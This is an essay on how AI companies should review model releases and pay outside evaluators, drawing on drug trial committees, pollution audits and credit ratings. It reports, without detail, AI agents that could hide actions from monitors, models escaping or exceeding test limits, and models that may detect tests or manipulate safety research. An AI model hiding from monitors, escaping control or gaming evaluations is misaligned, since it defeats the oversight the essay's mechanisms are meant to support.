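Triggers based on capability are hard to write. In February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. By July, the threshold would be crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that probably included automated research. Doubling means that if AI normally improves ninefold in a year, it would improve 81-fold instead. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on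 a Gizmodo report, says that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it should treat the threshold as reached, eight days after warning only that it might be getting close. Nothing in the article suggests a new model in between, so the company seems to have reassessed its expectations.

A designer can back up these judgements with triggers that need no interpretation, such as the day a model first gets access to the open internet or the company's own code.

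### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it liked. The release of such a model goes ahead if reviewers must show that it is dangerous, but may well have to wait if the company must show that it is safe.

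The burden of proof naturally falls on the company, since it controls the model, the computers and most of the people who could produce the evidence. Anthropic agrees in principle. Its policy recommends that every frontier developer above certain thresholds make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. But the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to meeting that standard regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer also normally judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

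Reviewers can challenge each part of such an argument, or safety case, separately. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) into eight claims. The third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on either experience with earlier models or its own tests alone, and "somewhat unlikely" based on two arguments about training.

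Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose each would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their previous value. If the arguments are independent, together they cut the odds to 1/81 of the starting value. If they all depend on the same tests, and the model can detect when it is being tested, together they may cut the odds only to a third. Reviewers should ask which single mistake would invalidate several arguments at once, and assign one member to look for it.

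Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left 40% of the hazards open. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of confirming that there were none.

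Mowshowitz raises a similar worry about AI companies' risk reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on his blog, thezvi. He argues that a company could easily game the reports and that it is unclear who would decide whether one is good enough. A burden of proof is effective only if someone is prepared to reject an inadequate argument.

### What the reviewers read

Reviewers who know that a launch is worth $500 million, or that the sales team has promised it for Thursday, will find that hard to ignore. The simplest remedy is to keep revenue forecasts and launch dates out of the papers reviewers receive, and to keep product executives out of the meeting. This does little harm to the review, because none of it bears on how dangerous the model is. Reviewers could still learn the launch date from the news, so the company would also have to wait until the review is finished to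 announce one.

Other commercial facts are harder to exclude. Benefits to users are a legitimate reason to accept some risk, and Anthropic's reports must explain why the benefits justify the risks. Rivals' products also matter, since a model adds little danger if attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. When this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's policy requires the report to compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors'. The comparison is relevant evidence, but it also reminds reviewers that the company may be falling behind.

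A review body can decide in two stages. First it estimates the risk from the model itself, using papers that contain nothing about rivals, benefits or money, and records the estimate. Then it reads the remaining papers and decides on the release. If members lower their risk estimate after reading about a competitor, the change will be visible in the record.

The body should also require the company to submit every run of each test and list any planned tests it dropped. Otherwise, a company that runs a test ten times could submit only the most reassuring run. Reviewers should be especially wary of evidence that the model under review helped produce, and could refuse to rely on it until people or another developer's model reproduces it. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate it.

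### The monitoring committees of clinical trials

Medicine has used bodies that work in this kind of isolation for decades. In many large drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, don't know who is getting it. But someone has to check the results during the trial in case the drug is killing people. A data monitoring committee does this, typically a few doctors and a statistician with no stake in the drug.

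A statistician outside the team running the trial prepares a sealed report comparing the patients on the drug with the others. The committee discusses practical matters with the sponsor, then sends the sponsor's staff out and opens the report. Afterwards it tells the sponsor only whether it recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. A charter agreed before the first results arrive sets who sits on the committee, when it meets, who may see what, and the limits for stopping the trial.

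Those limits have to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a committee checks a useless drug five times and stops as soon as a difference reaches the usual 5% level of significance, it will wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time. A common set of limits, named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, keeps the overall chance of this error at 5%. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing.

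| Share of the data collected | Stop if the p-value is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.041 |

Early in the trial, only an overwhelming difference is enough to stop it. Committees often set limits that require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because people could die while the committee waits for near-certainty.

AI companies face a version of this problem when they patch a model and retest it until it passes. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing any one round of tests by luck, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent rounds. A charter could limit the number of rounds or require a better score each time.

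The system can work when a great deal of money is at stake. By late 2006, Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug that its executives were still praising to investors at the end of November. Days later, the trial's monitoring committee found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among those not taking it. On a Saturday, the committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer stopped it that day. Pfizer's shares fell by about a tenth on Monday. The committee could only advise, but a sponsor that ignored such a warning would have had to explain itself to regulators and perhaps to the courts.

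This approach has also failed. In 1999 the committee overseeing a trial of the painkiller Vioxx saw more heart problems among patients on the drug than among those on an older one, and let the trial continue. The committee may have had an honest reason, since the older drug might have protected the heart. But its chair owned shares in Merck, which made Vioxx, and took a consulting contract from the company. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

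Secrecy can also fail. In 2015 Orexigen, the maker of the diet pill Contrave, disclosed early results from an ongoing trial in a patent. The results suggested a 41% reduction in heart attacks, strokes and related deaths, and the company's share price jumped. With half the data in, the apparent reduction had shrunk to 12%, which could easily have been due to chance, and the trial ended early.

Letting a review body report to someone besides the sponsor can help when the sponsor misuses results. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee, which knew of newer data, complained to the company and to a US government research institute, and the institute published the concern within a day. AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%. An AI review body could likewise have the right to write to a regulator without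 asking the company first.

The comparison has limits. A trial committee compares two randomly chosen groups and counts events such as deaths, whereas an AI reviewer has no control group and has to judge harms that may appear only after release. Builders also need test results to fix the model, so they can't be blind to all of them. But a company could keep one set of tests for development and give reviewers a second, sealed set to use only for the release decision, so that the builders couldn't train the model to pass it, even by accident.

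It is also harder to set limits for AI in advance. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests ahead of time because the most accurate ones changed so often. It could still set the tests and passing scores at the start of each training run and let only the reviewers change them after that.

### A vote among five members

The voting rule determines how many mistaken members it takes to produce a mistaken decision. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of approving an unsafe model and an 80% chance of approving a safe one, and that they judge independently. The probability that at least three approve the unsafe model is

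10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16%.

Now suppose that pressure on all of them, such as a rival's launch, raises the 30% to 60%.

| Votes needed | Unsafe model passes | Unsafe model passes under pressure | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% | 68% | 94% |
| Four of five | 3% | 34% | 74% |
| All five | 0.2% | 8% | 33% |

Requiring a unanimous vote for release blocks most safe models. If ten models in every hundred are unsafe, a majority rule lets through one or two of those and blocks about five safe ones. A unanimity rule lets through almost no unsafe models but blocks about 60 safe ones. A company will soon look for a way around reviewers who turn down two in every three safe models.

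Protecting members from pressure also seems to matter more than requiring an extra vote. In the table, a body that needs four of five votes to approve a release passes an unsafe model 34% of the time when its members are under pressure, about twice as often as a simple majority does without pressure.

These figures assume that members make up their own minds. If four of them follow the chair, only one judgment counts, and without pressure the unsafe model passes 30% of the time under any of the three rules. Members should therefore write down a vote before discussion and vote again afterwards, and the body should keep a record of both. A majority is probably enough for a release that the company can reverse, while publishing weights could justify requiring four votes.

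### Deadlines, dissent and overrides

A time limit protects the company from reviewers who never finish, but whoever writes the procedure has to decide what happens when the limit expires. Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence was poor and kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. For more than a year the company pressed her to approve it, until reports linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

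Kelsey's persistence made up for a bad default, but a designer shouldn't count on reviewers being that persistent. A compromise between approval and refusal by default is to start the review period only when the file is complete, allow one extension with written reasons, and then send an undecided case to the board, with the launch on hold until the board votes. Mynavi News reports that Amodei's proposed law has an extendable limit of this kind. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a public agency could extend the wait.

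The order of the steps also matters. When Anthropic commissions an outside review of a risk report, it sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require it.

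Written dissent gives whoever handles the decision next specific objections to act on. Anthropic's board and trust receive the internal criticism of a risk report along with the decision, so they at least learn what the objections were. The Bank of England also publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, which makes members answer for their judgement. Doing the same for AI reviewers who work for the company may expose them to their colleagues' anger. A company could instead give the names to the board immediately and publish them a year later.

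British ministries have a good procedure for overriding objections. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that the ministry's top official considers improper or wasteful, the official can demand a written order, called a ministerial direction. The official then complies, but the order goes to the public auditor and usually becomes public. In 2015 ministers issued one to give £3 million to Kids Company, a charity, against official advice. The charity closed within days of getting the money, and the public could see which ministers had insisted on the payment. An AI company could similarly require its chief executive to sign an order before releasing a model over the reviewers' objection, and send that order to the board before the launch. This wouldn't stop a determined executive, but it would prevent the executive from later claiming that nobody had objected.

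### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic went beyond procedure and committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The promise had an exception from the start, and GovAI traces how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing towards a global catastrophe. From October 2024 something close to ordinary competition could release Anthropic from its promise, because it was enough that another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

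In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including early-warning tests, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level safeguards but without those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to its October 2024 revision.

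In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause promise and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but kept the safeguards already in place. Its stated reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

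Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, had long seen such promises as provisional. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared them to a rough first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He also thinks the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly pause, so staff were under pressure to find that it hadn't. He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused alone during that period might look alarmist, and its rivals would carry on.

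Anthropic could have addressed the strong point about distorted judgement without dropping its promise. It had attached a heavy penalty to a finding that its own staff had to make, and it could have kept the penalty and had someone else make the finding. Pfizer lost a great deal of money when a committee found that torcetrapib was killing people, but the prospect of that loss couldn't distort the finding much, because Pfizer didn't make it.

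Critics mostly object to the broken promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. In the second part, he reads the new policy as a plan that the company can change at any time. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came round to it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. A promise like that would burden the company little, so the company would be more likely to keep it in a close race with competitors.

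### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's remaining promise to pause depends on its rivals. For models above the threshold for automated research, the current policy requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. A third clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a rival has adopted at a similar or lower cost, but does not necessarily require a delay.

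Neither delay clause covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The 2013 race model predicts the most risk-taking in that situation, and Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite suggests that the company expects such a race. Anthropic also has no duty to wait when it lacks clear evidence about its rivals, so the burden of proof falls on whoever argues for delay.

By contrast, OpenAI's clause starts with firm requirements that the company may loosen after a rival's release. A release is easier to observe than a rival's private progress, so outsiders can check whether OpenAI was entitled to use the clause. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubt that any one company can slow down without help from regulators.

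Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down a little without a binding promise. In November 2026 it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. Even over six generations of models, they would add only 84 days.

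Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the stronger criticism that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the delay ends. Amodei (2026) also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He may well mean it, but he doesn't specify what evidence would convince the company or who would judge that evidence.

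Any advance commitment also needs a rule for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A 90-day notice period would give employees, regulators and the trust time to object. If models already in training stayed under the old version, no company could relax its rules to release a product they were holding up. OpenAI had the opportunity to relax its rules in this way for Astra in August 2026.

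## Choosing and paying outside evaluators

Even a careful review relies mostly on evidence from the company that wants to launch the model. Outside evaluators, who test a developer's models or check its safety claims but aren't employed by it, can give a second opinion. But the developer usually chooses them, decides what they may see and often pays them, so they can face commercial pressure too.

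### How a company gets a lenient evaluator

A company can get a favourable report without bribery if it hires the evaluator with the most lenient reputation, and evaluators who know this have a reason to be lenient. Repeat business adds to the pressure, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report may lose every later contract with that client.

Even if every evaluator is honest, a company can get a misleading pass by hiring several and publishing only the best result, just as it could by retesting a model until it passes. If an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one evaluator's tests, a company that tries three evaluators will get at least one pass about 66% of the time.

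The company can also influence the result without affecting anyone's motives. It can give access to the finished model but not to earlier versions, define the question so narrowly that it excludes worrying findings, or keep the right to edit the report. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the company may then write a reassuring report, because they saw only reassuring evidence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

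The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had to send the regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure emissions. The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost an estimated 40,000.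 Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

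The remaining plants kept the old system, and late in the second year the engineers also measured a sample of them. Auditors under the old system had reported particles in smoke above the legal limit at 7% of plants, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

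Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system. So the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old system. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished hardest. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, so its size is less certain than the change in reporting.

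Duflo and her co-authors introduced the changes as a package, so they can't separate the effects of random assignment, the common pool, the repeat measurements and the accuracy pay. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests it had its own effect, but they didn't randomise its timing. They also think the parts depend on one another. A common pool does little if plants can still pick a lenient auditor, and auditors with higher pay could still take side payments if nobody checks their work.

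The old rules in Gujarat limited repeat business and threatened auditors with the loss of their certificates, but neither measure stopped the false reports. An auditor who has to leave one plant after three years still wants the next plant to hire him, and the threat of losing a certificate does little to deter him if reports are rarely checked.

Evaluating AI differs from auditing pollution in two ways. First, two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. A repeat check would therefore work for specific tests, such as whether a model can write a particular attack, but less well for overall judgements. Second, the plants had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. An accurate report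 on an AI model will change much less if nobody who reads it can stop the release.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between those dates to study bonds issued from 1971 to 1978 that both agencies had rated.

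When only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was mainly among bonds likely to bring in large fees and bonds of weaker quality, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

Moody's is a useful comparison because its source of income didn't change in 1974. A stronger economy, for instance, should have raised both agencies' ratings. Still, the study covers only one switch by one agency, and S&P may have learned more about the companies once it dealt with them directly. But Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, and better information wouldn't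 obviously explain that pattern.

Investors once paid for credit ratings, but a similar arrangement would be difficult for AI evaluations. Investors wanted accurate ratings because they could lose money on a bad bond. But the people most at risk from a dangerous model often aren't its customers and have no reason to subscribe to reports about it.

### METR and the price of access

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, has largely avoided the payment problem. By its own account, it is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so donors can evidently pay for serious work. However, METR accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models, which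 a company could withdraw.

Access is harder to get without the company's goodwill. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning and supplied a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the resulting post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. Lawyers may have real secrets to protect, but a communications team mainly protects the company's reputation, and readers can't know what it would have refused to approve.

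METR got more access that summer, when it and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the removals. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

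Findings like these are evidence that METR doesn't go easy on the companies that give it access. It also found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. But METR published seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and systems between October 2025 and early November 2026. An evaluator who returns often works faster and knows where to look, but also has more to lose from a dispute with the developer. A contract could reduce that worry by guaranteeing access to, say, the developer's next three models, whatever the first report concludes.

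### OpenAI's four assessors

An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside a company instead of testing its models from outside. Anthropic pledged to take in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI was then under pressure because its models had escaped in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had investigated the escape, but they got only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

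On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms on thezvi:

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than METR had proposed, with a second assessment still under negotiation |
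| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that staff can find and fix faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

The assessors can see much that outsiders normally can't, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But an employee can also ask any colleague a question and read what colleagues write to one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that none of the assessors can use Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone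 else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee is unlikely to come forward.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral observer, but other outlets describe similar restrictions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI promised not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but a company can describe almost any fact about an unreleased model as intellectual property, so it matters who settles disputes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts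 of interest and cooling-off periods.

For release decisions, the narrow scope is probably a bigger problem than the missing Slack accounts. The list OpenAI published in September of what it wanted assessors to examine included whether teams follow the conditions of a safety case, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is a follow-on that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results influence release decisions.

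The rules on publication are better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the findings.

Goodfire is different because its work helps OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to criticise a possible buyer. OpenAI can learn plenty from Goodfire, but the public should rely on the other three for an independent view.

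Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely on the investigation of the July escape, and OpenAI said it fired them over improper sharing of information with outside collaborators. They may have a grievance, and it isn't clear from outside whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, their former colleagues have good reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

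OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments under a White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, so the programme isn't purely an act of generosity. It is still a real advance on testing a finished model through an API. But it doesn't give assessors the access employees have, and OpenAI would do better to admit that than to rely on the word "deep".

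### Anthropic's reviewers

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's outside reviewers. This prevents Anthropic from picking a friendly reviewer without telling anyone, which is the easiest way to get a lenient review. According to Anthropic, the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report.

But the company still chooses which reviewers to propose. If it proposes only those it feels comfortable with, the trust can reject each one but may never hear of a tougher one. Since 2002, American law has gone further for financial audits by requiring a committee of independent directors at each listed company to appoint the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. Anthropic could similarly let the trust find and hire the reviewer itself, with a budget that the company can't cut after a bad report.

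Anthropic gave outside reviewers both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its first pilot report on sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who has read both can judge whether the redactions hide anything important, which a reader of the public version can't do.

### When a company has good reason to redact

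Some secrecy protects the public. A report that explains exactly how an AI agent can escape monitoring can serve as instructions for doing so until the company fixes the flaw. Details of training methods could also help a less careful rival catch up, and companies told Reuters that they feared evaluators might take such secrets to competitors.

Evaluators can be a security risk. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had reported incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of a test. A developer can reasonably require evaluators to work on the developer's computers and premises, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood.

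These reasons can justify withholding details, but rarely a conclusion. A company can hide the code that defeats its monitor and still let the evaluator publish that the monitor failed. The case for redaction is also weaker when the company has another motive for it. In November, the state of California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit has a legal motive to keep evidence of further incidents out of public reports, and it can easily present that motive as a security concern.

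A fair contract would require the company to explain each deletion and would let the evaluator disclose that a deletion happened and whether it changes the conclusion. Security researchers commonly give software makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and OpenAI's September principles similarly ask for time to fix findings. Such a delay makes sense for the public report, but the people making the release decision need the full report before the launch.

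### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. They would examine the company's models and the company as a whole, including how it deploys models internally, guards against theft and makes safety decisions. An auditor could then ask why a chief executive overrode a warning, which a team hired to test one model would have no reason to do.

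The paper divides audits into four levels, according to how much confidence they justify:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Recommended now for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | More confidential information, less trust in company statements and a view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
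| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and wider checks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The distinction between levels would stop a company from presenting a short test of one model as an audit of everything the company does. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, because a change to a model can make the findings misleading within days or weeks. An audit of last month's version may therefore be of little use in deciding whether to release the current one.

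One proposal for protecting auditors' independence calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. The full audit report would go to the board and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a redacted version. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", using government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

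Payment is the least developed part of their summary of the scheme. They call only for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. Accreditation won't do much by itself, judging by Gujarat, where auditors misreported even though they could lose their certificates. The body in charge would also have to repeat a sample of the audits without notice and publish which auditors got them wrong.

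The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could get more work if its proposals became law. Such a scheme would be hard to write without the few people who have done outside evaluations. But because their organizations could benefit, someone else should set the fees and the standards.

### Outside evaluation in European and Californian rules

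The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent outside evaluators to test the models that pose the most serious risks. It allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

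The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it rewards a company for not finding one. A regulator could mostly fix this by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and asking the company why none of them was suitable. The code also lets developers choose their own evaluators, so a developer can comply and still shop around for a lenient one.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as signed in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the act itself doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Disclosure helps outsiders notice a company that uses no evaluators or changes them after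 every critical report, but it does little to stop an evaluator from being lenient in order to be hired again.

### Paying from a common pool

The Gujarat system could work for AI with some changes. Developers would pay a levy into a pool, and an independent administrator would pay evaluators from it at fixed rates. The levy could be small. At 0.1% of revenue, Anthropic would have paid about $17 million for the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that level would total $68 million, almost as much as METR's donors committed in six months.

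The administrator could draw evaluators by lot from only the two or three organisations qualified for each kind of test, because someone who is good at finding software flaws may know nothing about viruses. A developer could object to one of them over a stated conflict of interest, but couldn't name a replacement. With so few candidates, the same evaluators would often return to the same company, though they would no longer depend on that company for the invitation.

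A second evaluator would then repeat a random fifth of the tests. If the first evaluator had misreported ten results, the chance that at least one would be retested is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The administrator could pay a bonus for accuracy on tests with clear answers, but should avoid paying for agreement on matters of judgement, since that would encourage evaluators to copy one another.

A pool needs legal backing, because a company that dislikes its evaluator could otherwise stop contributing or refuse access. Until a law provides that backing, the best option a company can adopt by itself is probably to have a trust or a committee of independent directors hire the evaluator.

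| Model | Who selects | Who pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The developer | The developer | Gujarat's old audit system | The developer can shop for leniency |
| Donor-funded evaluator | The developer invites | Donors | METR | The developer can stop inviting it |
| Approval by a trust | The developer proposes and the trust approves | The developer or donors | Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The trust may see only comfortable choices |
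| Hire by independent directors | A board committee | The company | Financial audits of US listed companies | The directors may share the company's interests |
| Payment by users | Subscribers choose which agency to trust | Subscribers | Bond ratings before the 1970s | People at risk may not subscribe, and the evaluator may lack access |
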